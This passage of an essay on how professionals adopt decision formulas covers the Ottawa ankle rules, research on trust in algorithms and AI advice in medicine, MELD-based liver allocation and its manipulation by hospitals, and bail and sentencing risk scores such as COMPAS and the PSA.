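The most obvious difference is the number of inputs. A doctor can remember three checks and do them during an ordinary examination, whereas the Leeds program needed a full form and someone to type it in. Stiell and colleagues also thought busy doctors would find a yes or no easier to use than a probability. But simplicity alone doesn't ensure adoption, since the Ottawa knee rule is also a short checklist from the same research group, and Graham and colleagues found it less known and less used than the ankle rule in all five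 countries.

The ankle rules got patients out of the department half an hour sooner, but the Leeds program took up a junior doctor's time, and most of its benefit went to the hospital and to patients who avoided an operation.

Who built the rule seems to have mattered less. Doctors designed both, and the 200 doctors in the ankle trial had not helped develop the rules they adopted. A local sponsor may matter more. Each hospital in the 1986 study had a project leader, usually a consultant surgeon, while the effort in north-west England lacked consultants' support, among other things.

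Fear of missing a fracture probably held some doctors back. In an earlier survey cited by Kharel and colleagues, 52 percent of emergency physicians said they would use a rule only if it caught every case. The ankle rules came close in early research, with one review estimating their sensitivity, the share of fractures they catch, at 99.4 percent in adults. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, estimated it at only 91 percent from 15 studies, whose results ranged from 59 to 100 percent. Three unusually poor studies lowered the average, so the rules may perform better when applied carefully, but a doctor who insists on certainty has some reason to hesitate.

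Payment could help explain the American figure. Skipping an X-ray saves money for a public health service but reduces the income of a hospital that bills for each one. The survey did not test this, and payment cannot be the full explanation, because France and Spain, like Britain, pay for most care publicly, and their doctors used the rules much less than British doctors did.

### What patients and colleagues think

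If status explains resistance, we would expect doctors to worry that relying on a rule makes them look less expert, and experiments suggest that it does. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow asked students to imagine seeing a doctor about a possible broken ankle. Each student read about a doctor who used no aid, a computer aid, or a computer aid from a prestigious medical centre. The students rated the unaided doctor as the best diagnostician. So did patients in a clinic waiting room, and so did medical students who read a similar story.

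In a follow-up, Shaffer and colleagues (2013) found that people marked a doctor down for consulting a computer but not for asking an expert colleague, so the penalty was not for needing help. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty among clinicians, who thought less of the skill of a doctor who relied on generative AI. The penalty was smaller if the doctor used the AI only to check a conclusion.

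Hospital records suggest that doctors may use decision rules without saying so. Kharel and colleagues report one study in which emergency physicians never wrote in the notes that they had used the ankle rules, while nurse practitioners in two other studies did so for 68 percent of patients. But when researchers looked for the rules' criteria in the notes instead, the figures were 77 percent for physicians and 71 percent for nurse practitioners. These are small studies from different hospitals, so the contrast may be accidental. Still, it is consistent with doctors being willing to follow a rule but preferring not to be seen doing so. It also suggests that the ankle rules have another advantage, since pressing on the bones and asking for four steps looks to a patient like an ordinary examination.

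Status is only part of the explanation. Only four of the 76 doctors in the 1986 survey disapproved of the Leeds program on principle, and patients in the ankle trial insisted on an X-ray in just 0.5 percent of cases. Doctors in the trial gave patients an information sheet, which the imaginary patients in the experiments did not get.

### Seeing a formula make mistakes

Other experiments study people's trust in a formula rather than in the person using it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people stake money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. One task involved forecasting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made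 the same kind of mistake.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. This supports giving professionals a limited power to override, which may win their consent with little loss of accuracy.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their estimates. People moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

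The two findings are compatible because only Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm make mistakes before deciding how far to trust it. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgment, and that national security professionals gave it less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates worse. Doctors resemble the people least likely to defer to an algorithm. They are experts, they compare a formula with their own judgment, and they see its errors in their own patients.

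### Custom, guidelines and lawsuits

Medical negligence law has traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. In most American states the jury hears expert witnesses describe customary practice and decides whether the defendant fell short of it. English courts have applied a similar test since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A new rule therefore offers little legal protection at first, because following it means departing from custom. Once most doctors follow the rule, it becomes customary and ignoring it becomes legally risky. This could help keep use of a rule high in countries where most doctors already use it and low where few do.

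A published guideline can be evidence in an American court, but it does not usually settle the case. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Andrew Hyams and colleagues, 1995) found that guidelines helped patients' lawyers build a case more often than they helped doctors defend one. Maine tried to change this in the 1990s by letting participating doctors use compliance with certain guidelines as a defence, while barring patients from using the same guidelines against them. Defendants hardly ever invoked any of these guidelines, including one on neck X-rays in emergency departments.

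In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement that shifts the legal standard from customary practice towards reasonable care and gives guidelines a larger role. State courts can choose whether to adopt it.

Some doctors fear lawsuits, but by their own accounts this is not their main concern about decision rules. In Graham's survey, 17 percent of respondents thought the rules made a lawsuit more likely, and about as many found them too simple. The legal test for negligence is too similar in England and America to explain the gap in their use of the ankle rules. Doctors' personal stakes differ more, because NHS hospitals have covered negligence claims against their doctors since 1990.

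Jurors may also be more lenient towards doctors who follow a rule than doctors expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave American adults a story in which a patient was harmed after an AI system advised the doctor on treatment. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they provided standard care, whatever the AI recommended.

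Overriding a warning carries more legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. They were less likely to do so when the researchers told them how often the AI raised false alarms.

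These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate, and most real claims settle before a jury hears them. If real jurors reason the same way, however, the law will encourage doctors to override the AI in only one direction, because they risk little by ordering a scan it rated unnecessary and a great deal by dismissing something it flagged.

### Following and overriding AI advice

Doctors still ignore good advice and accept bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, while they worked through difficult cases. These doctors scored hardly better than doctors who had only the usual reference sources, although GPT-4 alone outscored both groups.

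Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for the opposite error in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model and planted mistakes in some of it. Doctors who saw the faulty advice diagnosed less accurately than those who saw sound advice, even though all had been trained to use AI critically and could ignore the advice.

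In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license doctors, advised that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the decision and should record why if they depart from the AI's advice. This resembles the presumptive rule that the federal parole board used in the 1970s, except that a doctor can also be blamed for following the recommendation. European law is shifting some of the liability to manufacturers. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

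## Sharing out donor livers by score

A surgeon who exaggerates a patient's illness to get a donor liver takes it from another surgeon's patient, whereas a doctor who ignores the ankle rules and orders an unnecessary X-ray doesn't deprive anyone else of one. Since 27 February 2002, the American transplant system has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a formula that originally used three blood tests. The ranking is binding in that each liver is supposed to go to the first patient on the list whose doctor accepts it.

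### The old ranking and how hospitals gamed it

Congress created a national transplant network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), in 1984. Its contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the computer that ranks patients for each organ. Regional non-profit bodies, the organ procurement organisations, recover the organs and offer them to hospitals. There have never been enough organs for everyone who needs one. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (1999), surgeons transplanted more than 21,000 organs of all kinds in 1998, while about 62,000 people were waiting and about 4,000 a year were dying on the list.

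Priority for a donor liver at first depended on how long a patient had waited and whether the patient was in intensive care, on an ordinary ward or at home. In the late 1990s the network added the Child-Pugh score. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes it as the sum of five signs of liver failure, each graded from 1 to 3. Three of the signs come from blood tests. For the other two, a doctor judges how much fluid has collected in the abdomen and how much the failing liver has affected the patient's mind. The score sorted people with chronic disease into a few broad groups, and waiting time decided the order within each group. Only patients in intensive care could enter the most urgent group.

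Hospitals could manipulate all of these criteria. Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, blame the subjective grades for sending organs to the wrong patients. The Institute of Medicine found that the longer patients in the less urgent groups were on the list, the less likely they were either to die or to get a transplant. It suspected that doctors were listing some of them early to build up waiting time.

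The priority given to patients in intensive care was open to abuse too. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a federal lawsuit over its Chicago hospital. The suit alleged that in the late 1990s the hospital had moved patients up the liver list by putting them in intensive care when they did not need it. The whistleblower was one of the hospital's transplant surgeons. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, the economist Jason Snyder (2010) found signs of a wider problem. Once being in intensive care no longer gave patients priority, hospitals put fewer liver patients there, and the drop was steepest where several transplant centres competed for the same livers.

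### The fight over the Final Rule

In April 1998 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, issued a regulation known as the Final Rule. In *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network; Final Rule* (1998), HRSA objected that each centre used its own criteria for listing patients and rating their urgency, so nobody could compare need across centres, and that most livers stayed near the place of donation even when someone sicker was waiting elsewhere. The rule required the network to write "objective and measurable medical criteria" and to share organs more widely, but it contained no formula.

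Many surgeons and centres fought it, warning that wider sharing would close small centres, discourage donation and cause deaths. Some argued that the government had no authority over allocation. Money was also at stake. California Healthline's *ORGAN TRANSPLANTS* reported that the University of Pittsburgh stood to gain millions of dollars in business from broader sharing, and that both Pennsylvania senators wanted the government to step in. Congress suspended the regulation for a year and asked the Institute of Medicine to study it.

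The Institute's committee analysed about 68,000 liver patient records. It found little or no evidence that people would refuse to donate if a liver might leave their area, and no conclusive evidence that small centres would close. It recommended sharing livers across areas of at least nine million people. But it rejected the statistic that had dominated the debate, the median waiting time in each area, because it mostly reflected patients in no immediate danger. Both sides therefore claimed the report as a victory. A UNOS board member called on the government to withdraw the regulation, but the health secretary, Donna Shalala, went ahead with it.

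The committee also advised ranking less urgent patients by a point system based on medical condition and prognosis, not waiting time, but this advice drew less attention at the time. An amended Final Rule took effect in 2000, and the network adopted its formula two years later. It still offered most livers locally first, and the old local boundaries lasted until 2020. Surgeons accepted a common measure of need long before they accepted wider sharing, probably because the measure did not take livers away from any particular region.

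### Three blood tests

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had developed the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) to predict who would survive a procedure that reroutes blood through the liver. Further studies showed that it also predicted deaths among people waiting for a transplant. The original version for ranking patients was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

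Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling a result adds a fixed number of points, about 2.6 for bilirubin, 7.8 for INR and 6.6 for creatinine.

Take a patient with a bilirubin of 4 and a creatinine of 1.5, both in milligrams per decilitre, and an INR of 2:

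3.78 ln(4) + 11.2 ln(2) + 9.57 ln(1.5) + 6.43 = 5.2 + 7.8 + 3.9 + 6.4 ≈ 23

Russell Wiesner and colleagues (2003), in *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) and Allocation of Donor Livers*, checked the score against 3,437 people on the American list:

| MELD score | Died within three months, percent |
|---|---|
| 9 or less | 1.9 |
| 10–19 | 6.0 |
| 20–29 | 19.6 |
| 30–39 | 52.6 |
| 40 | 71.3 |

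In pairs of patients where one died within three months and the other did not, the one who died had the higher MELD score 83 percent of the time. The figure for the Child-Pugh score was 76 percent, even though that score includes a doctor's assessment of the patient.

The MELD score predicts death without a transplant, but not how long someone would live with a new liver. Ranking patients by survival after transplant might favour those who are younger or healthier. Putting the sickest first was a moral choice already set out in the Final Rule, and MELD was only a way to carry it out.

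### What changed after 2002

Richard Freeman and colleagues (2004), in *Results of the First Year of the New Liver Allocation Plan*, found that new registrations fell by 12 percent, with the largest drop among patients with low scores, as we would expect if doctors had been listing people early to collect waiting time. Deaths on the list fell by only about 3.5 percent, and the growing supply of livers would have saved some of these patients under any system.

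The change was bigger in Germany, where deaths on the waiting list fell from about 20 to 10 percent after the country adopted the score, according to *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models for the Prediction of 90-Day Mortality*. But people could cheat the formula. A patient on dialysis counts as having a creatinine of 4, whatever the blood test shows, because dialysis removes creatinine. Falsely reporting dialysis for the patient in the example would raise the score from 23 to 33. In 2012 investigators discovered that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified records to move patients up the list, in some cases by reporting dialysis that had never happened. A false report of dialysis is at least easier to check than an exaggerated assessment of a patient's confusion.

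### Why transplant surgeons accepted a formula

Doctors who resisted diagnostic rules were comparing a formula with their own judgment, whereas transplant surgeons were comparing one with what rival hospitals said about their patients. Each centre knew how to improve its own patients' positions and had to assume that others were doing the same. A surgeon who reported honestly put his own patients at a disadvantage, so even one who fully trusted his own judgment had reason to want every patient scored from laboratory results. Scoring was a form of legibility, but the outsiders who needed to check the decisions were other members of the profession.

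The surgeons also still decided whom to put on the list and whether to accept a particular liver, and doctors had designed the score. The status explanation fits reasonably well, since the formula constrained all surgeons equally and so did not lower any surgeon's standing.

Compulsion also mattered. Under a 1986 law, a transplant hospital that breaks the network's rules can lose its Medicare and Medicaid funding, and HRSA's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network; Final Rule* (1999) pointed out that this put a hospital's "economic survival" at stake. The government had made clear that the old ranking could not continue, though it had not demanded MELD specifically. The Chicago allegations explain less, because they became public only after MELD was in use.

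### Exceptions to the score

MELD works badly for patients with liver cancer. Someone with a small tumour may have nearly normal blood tests and so a low score, but the tumour can grow during a long wait until a transplant would no longer cure the cancer. The network therefore awards exception points. *Current Concepts in Hepatocellular Carcinoma and Liver Transplantation* reports that in 2014 a patient with a single tumour of 2 to 5 centimetres, or two or three tumours of up to 3 centimetres, received a score of 22 whatever the blood tests showed, and 25 after three months. The patient in the example, with a score of 23, would rank ahead of the cancer patient at first but behind after three months.

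These exceptions were also mechanical, but a committee had to decide how many points to give a patient for a tumour. The committee set the scores too high in 2002 and cut them the following year. George Ioannou and colleagues (2008) found that people with liver cancer received about a quarter of transplants in the first five years of MELD, up from under 5 percent in the five years before.

For rarer conditions, a doctor could ask a regional review board for extra points. The boards drew their members from the region's own transplant centres, so rival centres that had wanted a formula partly to avoid relying on each other's claims were again judging those claims. Some boards were more lenient than others. In 2019 the network replaced all eleven boards with one national board that followed common guidance, and it tied most exception scores to the scores at which other patients had recently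 received livers.

The formula itself tended to underrate how sick women were. It uses creatinine, which comes from muscle, and women on average have less muscle than men, so a woman tended to get a lower score than a man with equally damaged kidneys. Women were also more likely than men to die while waiting for a liver. The network had already added sodium to the formula in 2016, and in 2023 it adopted MELD 3.0, which also includes albumin, a blood protein, and gives women an extra 1.33 points. Ray Kim and colleagues (2021), who developed MELD 3.0, found that it was only slightly more accurate overall but would have moved a net 15 percent of the women who died into a higher priority band. The network states this advantage openly, as Bill Fair had once urged Congress to do in lending.

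### Organs offered out of sequence

A ranking only matters if procurement organisations follow it. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* reports that about 1 in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds went to someone out of sequence in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. For livers alone, Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 5 to 18 percent in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, with rates at individual procurement organisations ranging from 2 to 39 percent.

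The New York Times described how this worked in an investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). The usual method was an "open offer", in which a procurement organisation picked a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. One kidney went to a man 3,557 places below the 15-year-old at the top of the list.

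Other numerical rules had encouraged officials to skip the list. In 2020 regulators moved to grade procurement organisations on their results and to dismiss the worst performers from 2026, which gave the organisations a reason to place organs quickly. Hospitals were scored on the share of transplant patients who survive a year, and an open offer let them choose healthier people. The Times found that 80 percent of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but less than 40 percent did when officials skipped the list.

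Procurement organisations say that skipping patients on the waiting list saves organs from being thrown away. Their trade association, AOPO, calls it a "rescue pathway" for organs from older or sicker donors, which hospitals often refuse while the organs deteriorate. This is a serious defence, because a fair list doesn't help if the kidney is unusable by the time the right patient's turn comes. But 37 percent of the kidneys allocated out of sequence in 2024 were of above-average quality.

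OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* adds that more organs went unused as skipping increased, but procurement organisations were also recovering more marginal organs in those years and might have wasted even more without skipping. A more useful comparison by Henson and colleagues found that organisations that skipped more often did not get more livers from their donors, although hospitals that took more out-of-sequence offers did accept more livers overall. The kidney discard rate fell in 2025 as skipping became less common, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026). However, deceased donations also fell, so there may have been fewer difficult kidneys to place.

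Competition between hospitals, which had helped make MELD acceptable, did little to stop skipping. A hospital might never learn that its patient had lost an offer, especially if the procurement organisation had arranged the transplant by phone or text message. The network's oversight committee, mostly transplant doctors and procurement officials, closed more than 99.5 percent of cases without action.

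Federal regulators had known since 2022 that skipping was increasing. In February 2025, after the newspaper sent HRSA a summary of its findings, the agency ordered the network to produce a plan to stop the skipping. HRSA (2025) rejected the legal basis for the rescue defence. A clause in the Final Rule lets a hospital that already has an organ give it to a different patient if it would otherwise go to waste, but the clause doesn't allow procurement organisations to skip the list. That August the government launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence cases. By early 2026 the rate of skipping had fallen from nearly 20 percent to about 9 percent, according to a Times report quoted in *Good news for the weekend?*.

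Some patients' groups think the response has gone too far. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that skipping had largely resolved itself for lungs, and that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee.

The network's board is now trying to write a rule for the hard cases. OPTN (2026) describes draft proposals under which an offer would count only if it went through the network's computer, with a time stamp and a named patient. Kidneys that met set criteria for being hard to place would move to a faster route, where several hospitals could consider the same kidney at once. If more than one accepted it, the ranking would still decide who got it.

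## Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Judges can usually ignore a risk score without breaking a rule, because most scores in American courts are advisory. This differs from the transplant list, where skipping a patient breaks a rule even if the network rarely punishes it. Risk scores spread quickly after 2010, and dozens of courts still use them ten years after a 2016 scandal over race and secrecy.

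### Full jails and cash bail

In most of the United States, a judge can require someone who has been arrested to deposit money, known as cash bail, before going home to wait for trial. Anyone who cannot pay stays in jail, however small the risk of releasing them. On one day in 2012, according to the New Jersey Judiciary, 12 percent of the people in the state's county jails, more than 1,500 people, were there because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less. Meanwhile, defendants accused of violent crimes could be released if they had enough money for bail.

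New Jersey's chief justice, Stuart Rabner, says in his *Hobbs Lecture* (2020) that a report on the jail population helped prompt reform. Kentucky and Virginia adopted risk scores explicitly to reduce the number of people behind bars (American Constitution Society, 2018). The scores gave officials a reason unrelated to wealth for releasing people.

Researchers also suggested that algorithms could reduce crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite a simulation in which an algorithm chose whom to detain before trial and cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. The simulation assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, but in real courts judges still made them.

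### A public formula and a secret one

A philanthropic foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The ABA Journal's *Kentucky tests new assessment tool* describes how the foundation's staff went to Kentucky in 2011 to find out how little information a useful score would need. Kentucky had earlier used a point scale from the 1960s that counted family ties and employment. The PSA needs no interview. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender.

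The formula is the same everywhere and gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each court system then writes its own table, called a decision-making framework, to turn the scores into a recommendation, so local officials decide how much risk is too much. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge may accept, modify or ignore the result. The foundation did not disclose the factors during the Kentucky pilot but later published them with their weights.

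COMPAS is a commercial product from Northpointe, now called equivant. Its scores run from 1 to 10 and draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that the formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but refused to disclose the calculations.

The extra questions don't seem to have made COMPAS much more accurate. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple equation using only age and number of earlier convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS on the same defendants.

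### Kentucky's judges go back to old habits

Kentucky made a risk score mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, before the PSA was ready. Judges were to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The share of defendants who got out of jail before trial had risen only slightly even at first.

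Federal parole examiners in the 1970s mostly followed their presumptive guidelines, but the parole board had based those guidelines on its own past decisions. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, was trying to change what judges did, and a judge risked little by giving a weak reason for requiring cash bail.

### Virginia and the young offender problem

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended diverting people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison if they had low scores. Judges could disregard the recommendation, much as federal judges could disregard their guidelines after *Booker*.

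Stevenson and Doleac measured the recommendation's effect by comparing offenders just above and below the cut-off score, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those who qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So judges took the recommendations into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

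Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. If the scores had improved judges' predictions, this shift in sentencing should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4. A researcher who counts each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake will conclude that judges predict badly, when they may have predicted well and decided that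 the defendant deserved another chance. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

The score did not change racial gaps statewide, but they widened in the courts where judges relied on it most. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Judges also used their discretion to protect young defendants from the formula.

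Virginia's score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, and only for people with high scores, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover by letting them share the blame if someone they released reoffended. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for them than locking up someone who would not have. This explanation is speculative, but it would give scores a use unrelated to better prediction, one that the Illinois parole board of the 1930s never managed to get from its table.

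### New Jersey takes away the alternative

On 1 January 2017 New Jersey almost abolished cash bail. The same reform let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail, created a monitoring service for people awaiting trial and set time limits for cases. It also introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for judges and for police deciding whether to book someone into jail or issue a summons.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that New Jersey's reform reduced the number of people jailed at arrest and significantly reduced the time defendants spent in jail over the following month. Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?* reports that the jail population fell from more than 14,000 on a day in October 2012 to just over 8,000 on the same day in 2018. The bail industry had predicted much worse outcomes than those recorded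 between 2014 and 2017, when attendance at hearings fell from 92.7 to 89.4 percent and the share of released defendants charged with a new serious offence rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent.

Nobody can say how much of this was due to the score. Kentucky's judges could still require cash bail, while New Jersey's mostly could not, and that difference probably matters more than the score.

The PSA distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in New Jersey. Of those released between 2021 and 2023 with the lowest score for new crime, 11 to 13 percent faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 58 to 66 percent of those with the highest score. The violence flag was less good at separating defendants by risk. About 16 to 20 percent of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge, compared with about 8 percent of the rest.

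### Two randomised trials

In a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who set bail saw the PSA in half of first hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that seeing it moved the commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, for example, they released 45 percent without cash bail when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not.

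The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had no detectable effect on new charges, which defendants picked up in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. It also had no detectable effect on missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that requiring cash changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants, so even a very accurate forecast could not have helped much in deciding when to require it.

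A further analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have done worse. This result conflicts with the expectation that a formula will outperform human judgment in any fair comparison.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that every eligible defendant in custody would get a PSA from 3 January 2020. The county made this change without waiting for the final results, which came out four years later.

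A related trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 cases. Judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from either lawyer. The figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges who did not see the PSA demanded cash from about 80 percent of the defendants it would have recommended releasing without bail. Seeing the PSA lowered that share to about 72 percent, so judges still overrode most of its recommendations to release. They overrode it much less often in the other direction, releasing without bail only about 15 percent of the people it recommended against releasing that way.

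Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, while a judge needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. Some defendants will behave well with or without bail, some will reoffend either way, and demanding cash can make things worse for others. A high score doesn't show which of these groups a person belongs to.

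### *Loomis* and the right to see the formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sending him to prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a score when the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it was calculated.

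The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), unanimously allowing judges to consider COMPAS as long as it did not determine the sentence. The sentencing judge had met this condition by giving other reasons for the decision, as equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* points out. But the court required every report containing a score to carry a written warning about the score's limitations, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) sets out this requirement for defence lawyers. The warning had to mention that the method was a trade secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

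The court thus dealt with secrecy by limiting how much judges could rely on the score. This suits judges, who keep their discretion, but helps defendants less. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it, and nobody can tell afterwards how much it affected the decision.

### Error rates in Broward County

One of the sources the court cited was a ProPublica investigation published two months earlier. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records law to obtain COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and then searched court records for new offences over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table, which treats any score of 5 or more as a flag:

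| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasized the third row, which shows that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that the second row was the right test. Flagged defendants had roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever their race, so the flag did not mislead judges about black defendants.

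*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a mistake the reporters made in assembling the data. They kept too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The first two rows are therefore too high, but the error hardly affected the last two, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Northpointe's point stands as well, because the two claims are compatible. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a rule that catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group and is right about 60 percent of the people it flags:

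| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the rule catches | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the rule flags | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The rule treats the groups alike on both of the measures it started with, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a flag. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of reoffenders the rule catches and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

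share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = c × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

If a rule flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of flagged people in each group reoffend, but the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, then their false-alarm rates (the share of non-reoffenders flagged) must also differ, unless the rule never flags anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one. Officials could equalise the false-alarm rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but the risk indicated by a flag would then depend on race, and most people would call that discrimination too.

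This is the same disagreement McCorkell and Bradford had over credit scores, with jail at stake instead of a mortgage, and mathematics cannot settle it. Someone who has to act on a flag will care most about how often flagged defendants reoffend, while a defendant who will never reoffend will care most about his chance of being flagged. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count arrests or charges rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate how often black defendants reoffend, and a score that repeats this error can still look equally accurate for both races.

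The same arithmetic applies to judges. A judge who detains on instinct also wrongly detains some share of each race, but she records no score that a reporter could check. COMPAS's workings were secret, but it was still far easier to audit than the people it advised. Porter's account of numbers as protection against distrust needs qualifying, because recording a number for every defendant also gave critics the means to attack COMPAS.

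### Opposition from both sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had spent years urging courts to adopt risk scores, withdrew its support in February 2020. It had come to believe that scores built on data from an unequal system could not help make that system fair.

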